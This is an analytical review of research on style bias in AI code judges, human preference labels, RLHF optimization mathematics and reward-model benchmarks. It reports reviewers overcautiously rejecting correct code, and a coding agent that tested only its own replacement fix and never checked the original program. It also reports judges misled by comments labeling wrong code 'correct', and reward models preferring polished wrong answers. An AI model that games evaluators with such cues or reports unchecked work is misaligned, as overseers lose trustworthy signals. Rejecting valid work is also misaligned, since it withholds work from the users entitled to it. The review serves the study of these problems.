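Moon and colleagues conclude that larger models are not more robust, partly because false descriptions affected GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B more than they affected the smaller versions. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the larger models, because Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 12% of the correct Python programs to begin with, so its acceptance rate had little room to fall.

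Random variable names such as `zhVMfD` are unconventional, yet they made all six judges accept more wrong Python programs, so the experiment does not show that AI judges prefer conventional code. The researchers also varied the length of the names with Gemini 2.0 Flash. One-letter names made the judge stricter, but names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length. Longer names are often more descriptive in real code, so the judge may have treated length as a sign of care. Enough unused code had a similar effect. Adding eight unused functions raised the share of wrong programs that Gemini accepted from 36.5% to 53%.

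The results for comments are more relevant to the leap-year functions. The polished function includes "Return True if the given year is a leap year", which is ordinary documentation but also implies that the function works. A judge that gives weight to the words "correct code" might give some to this sentence too. Moon and colleagues did not test ordinary documentation, so this is only a plausible extension of their results. Jadhav and colleagues, who found almost no style penalty for programming answers, did not vary documentation either.

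Asking the judge to reason is not a complete safeguard. In one example from Moon and colleagues, the judge reasoned soundly about a wrong program but still accepted it once the comment labeled it correct. The researchers had Gemini write test cases first and work through them without running the program. The "correct code" comment then raised its acceptance of wrong Python programs by 6.7 points instead of 11.7, but its accuracy on unaltered programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

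### Newer reviewers and the correct code they reject

Moon and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (November 2026) tested six much newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5 ran at high effort, and the other five ran with their default reasoning settings. Farrag was repeating a study by Jin and Chen, who had found that AI reviewers reject a lot of correct code, especially when the prompt asks them to explain the problem and fix it.

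In the original study, reviewers rejected an average of 42% of the correct programs when they gave only a verdict, and 61% when they also had to provide an explanation and a fix. With the same programs and scoring, Farrag's reviewers rejected 15% and 20%, respectively. The newer models were much less likely to reject correct code, although the two studies also differed in settings and system prompts.

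Many of the remaining rejections were justified. Farrag discovered that the tests released with one of the three benchmarks had never run, and removed programs with unreliable labels. Further checks showed that 79 of the remaining programs labeled correct failed on valid inputs. Farrag found the defect in 39 of these by following up on reviewers' rejections, and a reviewer had already named it in 29 of the 39. With corrected labels, the reviewers rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also gave an explanation and a fix. These rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs the reviewers had rejected.

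Mistaken labels matter less for Moon and colleagues' main finding, because they compared verdicts on the same program before and after an alteration, and a wrong label cannot make those verdicts differ.

Encouragingly, Farrag's reviewers accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs, whereas Moon and colleagues' judges accepted between 5% and 44% of the unaltered wrong programs, depending on the model and language. In one case, Claude Haiku 5.5 reviewed a short function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It traced an example, showed that the function would keep calling itself with the same arguments, and supplied a working correction. A hurried reader might miss this kind of logical error in tidy code. However, the two studies used different buggy programs, and Farrag's came from public benchmarks that the models may have seen in training. They were also short functions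 with written requirements, which are easier to check than a change to a large project.

Other studies that Farrag cites also found reviewers that were too strict. In a 2026 test by Mahmud, twelve current models reviewed code for designing computer chips and rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones. In 2025 Crupi and colleagues found that AI judges underestimated the correctness of code written by people. A 2024 study by Tong and Zhang comes closest to showing a preference for convention. An AI evaluator in that study was too hard on partly correct code because it demanded error handling, which is often good practice but was not required by the task.

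Stronger models made fewer of these mistakes. On the labels from Farrag's first audit, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs when asked to explain and fix, compared with 18.6% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Being able to run code did not always help. An OpenAI coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra caught every buggy program but rejected 18.2% of the correct ones it reviewed. In Farrag's logs, when the agent ran code, it almost always replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only that, without checking whether the original needed fixing.

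Newer reasoning models are probably less swayed by appearances, but neither Moon and colleagues nor Farrag tested this directly. Jiang and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models judge code better than other models, and a reviewer that has correctly identified a bug has little reason to accept a comment denying it. Farrag did not alter names or comments, but the reviewers' verdicts still depended on more than the program. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, 158 of 2,537 verdicts on correct programs changed from acceptance to rejection, and 22 changed the other way. Some of these changes were probably random, since each reviewer answered each prompt only once, but chance alone would not explain the imbalance.

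## What human preference labels reveal about style

Preference datasets and public voting sites directly record how annotators judge model answers, which essay marks and code reviews can only suggest. Unlike the experiments on code, however, these records do not hold content fixed while varying style, so researchers have to separate the two statistically.

### Typical answers and helpfulness ratings

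The main measurement of typicality bias comes from *Verbalized Sampling*, which Jiayi Zhang and colleagues released in October 2025 and which later appeared at the ICML 2026 conference. For any one prompt, their model of the reward for an answer *y* is

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \epsilon$$

Here *r* is the score that explains annotators' choices in the Bradley-Terry model, and *r*_true is how useful the answer really is. A base model assigns the answer probability π_ref(*y*) given the prompt, so the logarithm of this probability measures typicality. The weight α is the size of the bias toward typical answers. When α is positive, annotators favor the more typical of two equally useful answers. The noise term ε depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's.

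The researchers estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated each answer for correctness and overall helpfulness. They treated correctness as the measure of true usefulness and helpfulness as the reward. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers in which both answers had the same prompt and the same correctness rating. To measure how typical each answer was, they calculated its average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then used a regression to test whether the more typical answer tended to have the higher helpfulness rating.

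Raters favored more typical answers. The estimate of α was 0.57 when Llama's probabilities measured typicality and 0.65 when GLM's did, each with a standard error of about 0.07, so chance is an implausible explanation. When one answer was more typical than the other by one standard deviation of the differences in the data, it was rated more helpful about 59% of the time using Llama's probabilities and 60% using GLM's. This corresponds to a reward advantage of 0.35 to 0.39 points, close to the 0.41 points that the wrong leap-year function gained from a 60–40 vote.

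The researchers also ran the regression on all 28,283 pairs, including those with different correctness ratings, and added the difference in correctness as a variable. The estimates of α fell slightly, to 0.46 and 0.49. This analysis bears more directly on whether style can outweigh correctness, but it doesn't settle the question, because the published results give the weight of typicality without the weight of correctness. Both are needed to calculate how much typicality would make up for an error. The regression also assumes that typicality matters as much when one answer is plainly wrong as when both are right.

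As a further check, the researchers took 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and counted how often five smaller base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability. The rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement was weakest for OpenAI's collection of human judgments of summaries, where the lowest rate was within the margin of error of chance. These pairs were not matched for correctness, so a base model could agree with the labels just because it gives correct answers a higher probability. The labels in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4, so they are not direct evidence of human preferences.

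Later work already treats this annotator bias as established. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), for example, cites it as one reason preference optimization reduces output diversity. But the evidence from answers matched on correctness comes from a single dataset.

### Other explanations for the result

When two answers are equally correct, one may still be clearer, better organized or more complete, and annotators should then rate it as more helpful. Typicality probably captures some of these qualities. A base model calculates the probability of an answer given the prompt, so a true but off-topic statement will look atypical, and annotators are right to mark it down.

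Mistakes in the correctness ratings could also distort α. Annotators miss some errors, so if typical answers are right more often, as Ray and colleagues found for typical code, the more typical answer in a pair with equal ratings would still be right slightly more often. In that case, α could be positive even if annotators had no bias toward typical answers. But if conventional style raises an answer's correctness rating (a halo effect), the more typical answer in such a pair is actually less correct, and α understates the bias.

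*Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. An answer can be too short to be useful, but preferring factual errors to grammatical ones is harder to defend. Scoring each quality separately made AI judges considerably better at assessing factual accuracy but did not significantly improve the judgments of crowd workers, so asking people to rate correctness separately may not be enough to prevent this bias.

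Typicality may also be a proxy for length or format. Every extra token makes a whole answer less probable, and averaging the log-probability over tokens removes this most obvious effect of length. But words late in a long answer are often easier to predict than early ones, because the model has more context, and a numbered list makes the next number almost certain. Long or tidily formatted answers could therefore have higher averages, and annotators might prefer them for their length or layout.

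Zhang and colleagues controlled only for correctness. HelpSteer's annotators also rated coherence, complexity and verbosity, so researchers should be able to repeat the analysis with at least rough controls for clarity and length. The current result is evidence that annotators prefer typical answers among those they consider equally correct, but it does not show how much of that preference is for conventional style.

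The equation also doesn't match the regression, because it uses the log-probability of the whole answer while the regression uses the average per token. For a 200-token answer, the total is 200 times the average, so a weight of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to a weight of less than 0.003 on the total. The bias exists either way, but the choice changes predictions about its effect under optimization.

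### Length and formatting in public votes

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, is a website where users enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and ranks the language models by the resulting scores. The votes record the same kind of judgment as the preference labels in a developer's training set, and they come from people who chose the question themselves.

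LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), published by the research group that then ran the site, describes how to adjust the scores for style. Write β for each model's score. The adjusted formula is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \dots + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

Each *z* is the difference between the two answers on one style feature, and each γ is the weight of that feature. The features are length in tokens and the numbers of Markdown headers, lists and bold passages. LMSYS divides each difference by the sum for the two answers, so 20 extra tokens count for much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520. It then rescales the features to make their weights comparable. The regression estimates the models' scores and the style weights together. If users tend to vote for the longer answer regardless of which models wrote the answers,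 that tendency affects the weight for length rather than the models' scores.

Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaling gives each feature a standard deviation of one, an answer one standard deviation longer beats an equally strong model's answer about 56% of the time. A difference of one standard deviation in lists raises the chance of winning from 50% to less than 51%.

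When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so most of the apparent preference for lists overlapped with a preference for length. Adding length to the regression for typicality bias could shrink that estimate too.

The adjustment moved some models a long way in the overall ranking. Models can share a rank when their scores are too close to tell apart.

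| Model | Rank without adjustment | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for Markdown | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Four of these models were initially tied for sixth place, but they evidently won votes for different reasons. Grok-2 mini and GPT-4o mini ranked that high partly because of the length and formatting of their answers, while Claude 3 Opus ranked lower than it otherwise would have because its answers were plainer. The top model stayed first under every adjustment.

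LMSYS warns that these results are observational. An answer may be longer because it explains its reasoning, which can also make it more accurate. The regression would then count some real quality as an effect of length, and the adjusted ranking would be unfair to models that give fuller explanations.

*Preference Proxy Evaluations*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, compares what voters like with what is correct. It tests AI judges and reward models on 16,038 Arena votes and on 2,555 benchmark questions whose answers a program can check. One baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, appears from its name to always pick the longer answer. On difficult prompts it agreed with 59.8% of the votes, while the best AI judges reached only 68.6%, so length alone got more than halfway from chance to the best result. But when the same baseline had to pick the correct answer, it averaged 46%, slightly worse than chance,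 and only 31% on Python problems.

The two sets contain different questions, and four fairly weak models wrote the benchmark answers, so length might go along with quality more often in the answers that Arena users saw. Even so, the result makes it harder to argue that voters favor long answers only because long answers are more often right.

Votes still reveal a good deal about a model's ability. Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, used Arena data to estimate how much users had gained from better models. Improvements in the models' intelligence accounted for 61% of the gain for the average user, and 71% for coding.

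### Tone, emojis and a customized Llama 4

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), the site's researchers Chen, Chiang and colleagues added tone and emojis to the regression. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Length again had the largest weight, at 0.238. A very positive tone had a weight of 0.029 and a neutral one −0.026, while the number of emojis made almost no difference.

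In the raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The much smaller weights suggest that part of this gap comes from other differences between the answers, such as length or the ability of the models that wrote them. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

These results suggest that people don't always favor conventional style. Arena users tended to vote against a calm, factual tone, though it is conventional in reference works and technical documentation. They preferred longer, warmer answers. That may have become the usual style of chatbots, but it differs from the formal register that markers rewarded in student essays.

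In the same month, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, having tailored a version of it to this audience. Meta advertised an Arena score of 1417, which put the model in second place, slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that testers then noticed that the version on the site, which Meta described as optimized for conversation, was not the one it had released to the public.

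LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving Meta's model. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emojis, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena promised to update its policies and add the model's public version to the site.

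Adjusting for length and formatting moved the customized version from second to fifth place. The public version entered at 32nd. If the two versions were equally capable, the adjustment removed only a small part of the customized version's stylistic advantage. Chen and colleagues found that the customized version dropped when they also adjusted for tone, so some of the remaining advantage may have come from its enthusiasm. Its emojis probably didn't help much, given their weight in the regression.

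But the two versions may also have differed in ability, and Meta did not run a controlled comparison. The Decoder also points out that score differences between models on the site were often marginal, so a fall of 30 places can look more dramatic than it is. The case is good evidence that a developer can tune a model to win votes, but weaker evidence about how many of those votes came from style.

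### How Arena handles style in 2026

Arena now routinely adjusts its ranking for style. Arena's *FAQ* says the site uses the Bradley-Terry model partly because it is easy to extend with features such as style. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a third-party tracker, lists the style-adjusted ranking as the default view for text in late October 2026. Scale AI's competing leaderboard, described in its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, adjusts for length, Markdown and loading time.

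According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site stopped applying the adjustment to its ranking of search models in August 2025, after noticing that style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. The weight people give to length therefore depends on what they are asking for.

In May 2026 Arena corrected for two more biases. It had begun turning some ordinary chats into comparisons between two models, and found that users in these chats favored the answer on the left. They also favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. This may be because models from one company often write alike and users prefer a familiar style, or because an answer fits better when it continues in the style of the previous ones. Arena added a feature for each bias to the regression, as it had for length.

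Arena has also changed its rules on which models can appear. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) says the leaderboard includes only models generally available to the public, which would exclude a special version like Meta's.

### Labels without a stable preference

All these analyses assume that a label or vote expresses a preference. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many labels do not. It draws on decades of survey research, beginning with Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many seem to have had no opinion but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

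Annotators comparing two answers must choose one even when they see no meaningful difference, and time pressure encourages them to choose quickly. In other cases, they form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out, and might choose differently if the wording or order of the answers changed. Annotators may also interpret the question differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean emotionally supportive.

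Ghafouri and colleagues tested how much inconsistent annotators affect two datasets of human judgments, PRISM and PluriHarms. When they removed the annotators with the most inconsistent answers, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random answers would tend to cancel out, so shifts this large suggest that the inconsistent annotators also leaned in a particular direction.

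People disagree more about what is harmful than about whether a Python function works. The researchers accept that labels are likely to be sound when one answer is clearly better. They also accept that an annotator who picks the same answer in 75% of contexts has a weak but real preference, which is reasonable to use in training. They are concerned about choices that reflect no preference, or that follow surface wording and order.

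If some labels are random, they pull the estimate of typicality bias toward zero, so the bias in the remaining labels must be stronger than the estimate. For example, if half the labels in the HelpSteer pairs were random, the more typical answer would have to win 68% of the time in the other half to win 59% of the time overall.

But the preference may also be shallow. Annotators are most likely to have no strong opinion when two answers have equal correctness ratings, so a familiar phrase or tidy layout can decide which answer they prefer. The same annotators might ignore style as soon as they noticed an error. The lower estimates of α for the full set of pairs are compatible with this, although the difference is too small to be good evidence. Even if this is true, style could still decide between a correct answer and one with an error that the annotator has missed.

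Shallow and deep preferences have the same effect on a reward model if they produce the same labels. For example, Arena's users favor the left-hand answer consistently enough that the site corrects for it, though presumably none of them believes an answer is better for being on the left. Developers can remove this bias by randomizing the order, but they can't remove a style bias this way because style is part of the answer.

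Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing annotators some comparisons again in a later session, and varying the wording and order. Such a test could show whether an annotator's preference for clear formatting lasts or changes from day to day. A consistent preference could still be harmful, since an annotator can repeatedly prefer a polished answer and miss the same error in it each time.

Working conditions could also push many annotators in the same direction, and averaging their labels would not remove this shared bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that prolonged stress makes annotators favor emotionally intense, validating answers, but has only a plan for testing this so far. Fatigue could similarly make many annotators rely more on polish.

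## What the mathematics of optimization predicts

Preference optimization can turn a slight preference in the labels into a strong one in the trained model, because it pushes the model toward high-scoring answers instead of matching how often annotators chose each kind of answer. For the usual training objective, researchers can calculate exactly where this process would end if it ran to completion.

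### From the objective to the optimum

The objective is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Write π(*y*) for the probability that the trained model gives answer *y* to a certain prompt, and π_ref(*y*) for the reference model's probability. Training tries to maximize

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

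The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree on every probability and grows as the trained model favors answers that the reference model would rarely give. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives its usual value as between 0.01 and 0.1.

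To find the optimum, rewrite the reward as β log *e*^(*r*/β), so that both sums fit under one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is each answer's reference probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward. These products don't add up to one, but dividing them by their sum *Z* turns them into a probability distribution:

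$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals β log *Z* minus β times the divergence of π from π\*. Training can't change *Z*, so it can improve the objective only by bringing the model closer to π\*, and the optimum is π\* itself. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this kind of training amounts to matching a particular distribution. The rewards, the reference model and β determine that distribution before training begins. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that skips the reward model, has the same optimum.

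*Verbalized Sampling* takes the base model as the reference and inserts its equation for biased rewards, *r*_true + α log π_ref + ε. The exponential then splits into three factors. True usefulness contributes exp(*r*_true/β). The typicality term contributes π_ref raised to the power α/β, because taking the exponential undoes the logarithm. The noise term cancels against *Z*. Multiplying by the π_ref already in the formula gives

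$$\pi^*(y) \propto e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}$$

The exponent γ equals 1 + α/β. The 1 comes from the penalty that ties the model to the base model's habits. The α/β term comes from annotators' preference for typical answers, which favors those habits further. A small β magnifies the effect of this preference. If α is 0.2, γ is 3 when β is 0.1 and 21 when β is 0.01.

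### Three equally good answers

Suppose a prompt has three equally good answers, to which the base model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their true rewards are equal, so they cancel out. If γ is 3, the optimal probabilities are proportional to the cubes of the original ones, which are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Dividing each by their sum, 0.160, gives about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The least common answer falls from one in five to one in twenty, even though it is as good as the others.

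This is the predicted loss of output diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures such a loss by the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match. Here that probability rises from 0.38 to 0.64, which is equivalent to going from 2.6 equally likely answers to 1.6.

Without annotator bias, α is zero, γ is 1 and the three probabilities don't change. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this holds for any β, because answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities at the optimum. Under the formula, then, all of the loss in this example comes from the labels. With a very large γ, almost all the probability would go to the most typical answer, which researchers call *mode collapse*. The true rewards needn't be exactly equal, but their differences must be small compared with β, because the formula divides rewards by β before taking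 the exponential.

Raising probabilities to a power γ resembles lowering a model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its choices are. But temperature acts on one token at a time, whereas γ acts on whole answers, so users can't simply undo the effect by turning the temperature up. When Slocum and colleagues raised the temperature of a DPO-trained model, its short stories about doctors became more varied but contained many strings that weren't words.

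### A conventional error against an unusual correct answer

The same formula shows when a typical wrong answer would beat an unusual correct one. *Verbalized Sampling* doesn't work out this case, but it takes only one more step. Let *p*_wrong and *p*_correct be the base model's probabilities, and let Δ be the true reward advantage of being correct. Dividing one optimal probability by the other and taking logarithms shows that the wrong answer ends up likelier when

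$$(\alpha + \beta)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{wrong}}}{p_{\text{correct}}} > \Delta$$

Suppose the base model gives the wrong answer ten times as often as the correct one, and β is 0.1. With no typicality bias, the correct answer needs an advantage of 0.23 points in true usefulness to become as likely as the wrong one. If α is 0.5, it needs 1.38 points. In the Bradley-Terry model, judges who cared only about true usefulness would pick the correct answer 56% of the time with the smaller advantage and 80% with the larger one.

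So even if such judges preferred the correct answer three times out of four, training would increase the odds in favor of the error from 10 to 1 to about 17 to 1. The correct answer's advantage is about 1.10 points, and the threshold can't fall below α ln 10, or 1.15 points, however small β is. A smaller β relaxes the penalty and reduces the base model's direct influence, but it leaves the annotators' preference in the reward.

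GX-Chen and colleagues tested this condition in a simulation without bias. One answer had a reward of 1.0 and another 0.75, but the second was nearly seven times as likely under the reference model. The formula predicted that the trained model's preference would switch between them at a β of about 0.132. The trained model favored the likelier answer when β was 0.15 and the higher-reward answer when β was 0.10.

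*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which studies why models learn to agree with users, shows that training increases a behavior exactly when, among the base model's answers, the behavior is positively correlated with an exponential of the reward. An exponential gives the highest scores most of the weight. Most prompts have many possible wrong answers, and if some hide their errors well enough to score very high, training can make correct answers less common even when their average score is higher.

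In an invented example, half of a base model's answers are correct and score 1. A quarter are wrong and score 0. The remaining quarter are also wrong, but polished enough to score 1.5. Wrong answers average only 0.75, yet at a β of 0.1, polished errors make up about 99% of the optimal model's answers. With a much stronger KL penalty, a β of 2, the share of wrong answers falls only from 50% to 49%. A reward model can therefore favor correct answers on average and still produce a model that is nearly always wrong.

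### Putting in measured values

The α of 0.57 estimated from helpfulness ratings is a weight on the average log-probability per token, while the formula for γ uses a weight on the log-probability of the whole answer, so α has to be converted first. For answers of 200 tokens and a β of 0.1, the converted α gives a γ of about 1.03, and the three answers above would keep almost exactly their original shares. Without the conversion, γ would wrongly come out as 6.7.

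Even a γ this close to 1 can matter for long answers, whose total probabilities differ enormously. In the HelpSteer analysis, an answer one standard deviation more typical than another gained about 0.35 points of reward. If a reward model used the same scale, optimizing against it with a β of 0.1 would multiply the more typical answer's odds by *e*^3.5, or about 33. If a base model used two equally good styles equally often, and one was a standard deviation more typical, the optimal model would use that style 97% of the time. The predicted loss of diversity therefore doesn't depend on confusing the two measures, but its size is hard to judge from γ alone.

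The assumption about scale is harder to defend. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β can be interpreted only alongside the rewards used with it. The estimate of α comes from HelpSteer's rating scale, not from a reward model that a developer used in training, so it can't be compared directly with any developer's β.

The formula assumes that the base model is both the reference for the penalty and the measure of typicality, but developers often penalize distance from the fine-tuned model instead, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. In that case, the fine-tuned model's probabilities have an exponent of 1 and the base model's have an exponent of α/β. The result is similar only if fine-tuning hasn't much changed which answers are typical.

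Real training does not reach the optimum either. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as common. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1 would make one of two otherwise equally likely answers more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. No finite training run gets near such odds, and developers often stop early to avoid over-optimization. The formula is more useful for predicting which way training pushes a model than for predicting how far the model will move.

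### Majority preferences without typicality bias

Optimization can also reduce diversity when annotators have no typicality bias. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that even if the reward model exactly reproduces the division of opinion among annotators, the trained model doesn't. For two answers, the optimal model's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the annotators' odds raised to the power 1/β.

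If 80% of annotators prefer one of two answers that are equally likely under the reference model, the annotators' odds are 4 to 1. Slocum and colleagues calculate that with a β of 0.1, the optimal model's odds are 4¹⁰ to 1, so it gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. Their argument also applies to style, so if people slightly prefer one of two synonyms, the optimal model will use it almost every time. The 60–40 vote for the wrong leap-year function would become odds of about 58 to 1, even if the base model were equally likely to write either function.

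A β of 1 and a neutral reference model would reproduce the annotators' split, but Xiao and colleagues found that real reference models are far from neutral. They generated two answers to each prompt with Llama 2 7B and with OPT-1.3B, and one answer often had nearly all of the pair's combined probability. The reward models' preferences were much more even. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length is the cause, because each extra token makes the whole answer less probable. If so, the penalty favors short answers, which would partly offset the annotators' preference for long ones.

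Stopping training early reduces this bias but doesn't remove it from the target. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing KL divergence with related measures doesn't remove it either. Removing the reference model's influence entirely isn't practical. When they tried this with OPT-1.3B, the model no longer wrote natural text.

Papers differ on the role of the penalty. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes mode collapse to the usual direction of the KL divergence, from the trained model to the reference, and proposes approximating the reverse. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the direction matters less than the size of β and the gaps in reward and reference probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty keeps the probability of every answer the reference model can give above zero, and presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse. The guarantee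 is very weak, because an answer's probability could fall to 0.0001% without violating it.

GX-Chen and colleagues also observed collapse in an experiment that involved no judgment of style. They trained Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B to produce either the number 1 or the number 2, with the same verifiable reward for both. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary training runs produced a model that gave only one of the numbers, in most cases 1, which the base model already favored.

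The formula for the optimum doesn't explain this, because answers with equal rewards should keep their relative probabilities. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the steps of training. In their analysis, each step pushes an answer by its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average.

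Suppose a model writes "1" in 40% of its attempts, "2" in 20%, and something invalid in the rest. Valid answers get a reward of 1 and invalid ones get 0, so the average reward is 0.6 and each valid answer's reward exceeds it by 0.4. Training reinforces each answer in proportion to its frequency times this excess, which is 0.16 for "1" and 0.08 for "2". This makes "1" even more likely relative to "2", so the next update favors it by a larger ratio. A penalty opposes this process, but Sinha and colleagues argue that it doesn't remove the cause.

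Typicality bias and these effects of optimization can operate together. The labels help determine which answers become more likely, and a small β magnifies the increase. A majority of annotators could prefer something atypical, such as the enthusiastic tone that Arena users liked, and optimization would magnify that too. Typicality bias would make the majority lean toward the base model's favorites on many prompts. But the experiment with 1 and 2 shows that a model can also settle on its base model's favorite without any human labels, so a model becoming more typical isn't enough to show that its annotators favored typical answers. A clearer test would train two copies of the same base model with the same β, using labels that differ only in how strongly they favor typical answers.

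## Controlled tests of reward models

The formula for the optimum takes the rewards as given, so it can't show whether real reward models favor conventional style. Such a preference is easier to test for in a reward model than in a person, because a reward model gives the same answer the same score every time. Researchers can score one answer written in two styles, and any difference in score must come from whatever they changed.

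### Changing the style and keeping the content

It is hard to change only the style of an answer. Researchers usually have a language model rewrite the answer, and the model may also correct an error, smooth an awkward sentence or drop a detail. To address this, David Reber and colleagues proposed in 2025 that each answer be rewritten twice. To test length, they have a model lengthen the answer and then shorten the result, and they compare the long version with the new short one. Both have passed through the rewriting model, so its incidental changes are more likely to cancel out.

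To test whether style can outweigh correctness, researchers also need pairs in which the wrong answer has the more attractive style.

### Nine pairings of right and wrong answers

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) contains such pairs for 1,327 prompts in chat, mathematics, programming and safety. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, both right and wrong. In mathematics and programming, it answered each prompt several times, and the researchers used known answers and unit tests to pick one correct and one incorrect attempt. In chat, they prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors into correct answers, and annotators checked the results.

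GPT-4o's answers tended to be long and to use Markdown, the simple markup that produces headings, lists and bold text. The researchers had it remove the Markdown to get a detailed version in plain text, and then summarize that to get a concise version. Each prompt therefore had three correct and three wrong answers, which make nine pairs:

| | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed, with Markdown |
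|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct answer: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct answer: detailed, with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the hard pairs, the wrong answer is longer or better formatted. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on all three kinds of pair. One that judged only by length and formatting would get every easy pair right and every hard pair wrong.

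In the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment, a cat is both alive and dead until someone looks. A reward model gave 4.48 points to a sentence correctly describing the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the sentence wrong, but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a remark about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66. That is only 0.18 points above the correct sentence, but optimizing against this reward model with a β of 0.1 would multiply the odds of the longer wrong answer relative to the correct one by about six.

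Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The best on average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, chose the correct answer in 89.0% of easy pairs, 74.7% of normal pairs, where the styles matched, and 46.6% of hard pairs, where the wrong answer had the better style. That last score is slightly below the 50% expected from chance, and thirteen of the top 20 models scored below 50% on the hard pairs.

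The same model did worse in mathematics and programming than its overall figure suggests. It chose the correct answer in only 28.4% of the hard pairs in mathematics and 30.7% in programming, so it preferred the better-presented wrong answer about 70% of the time, which is direct evidence of style replacing correctness. The model also had the most trouble recognizing correct answers in these two subjects. Safety was much easier, because a refusal and a harmful answer differ in obvious ways. Like the hurried annotator with the leap-year functions, the reward model seems to have relied more on style when it had trouble judging the content.

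Nvidia's Nemotron-340B-Reward rates correctness separately from verbosity, but its correctness ratings for right and wrong answers still largely overlapped in mathematics and programming.

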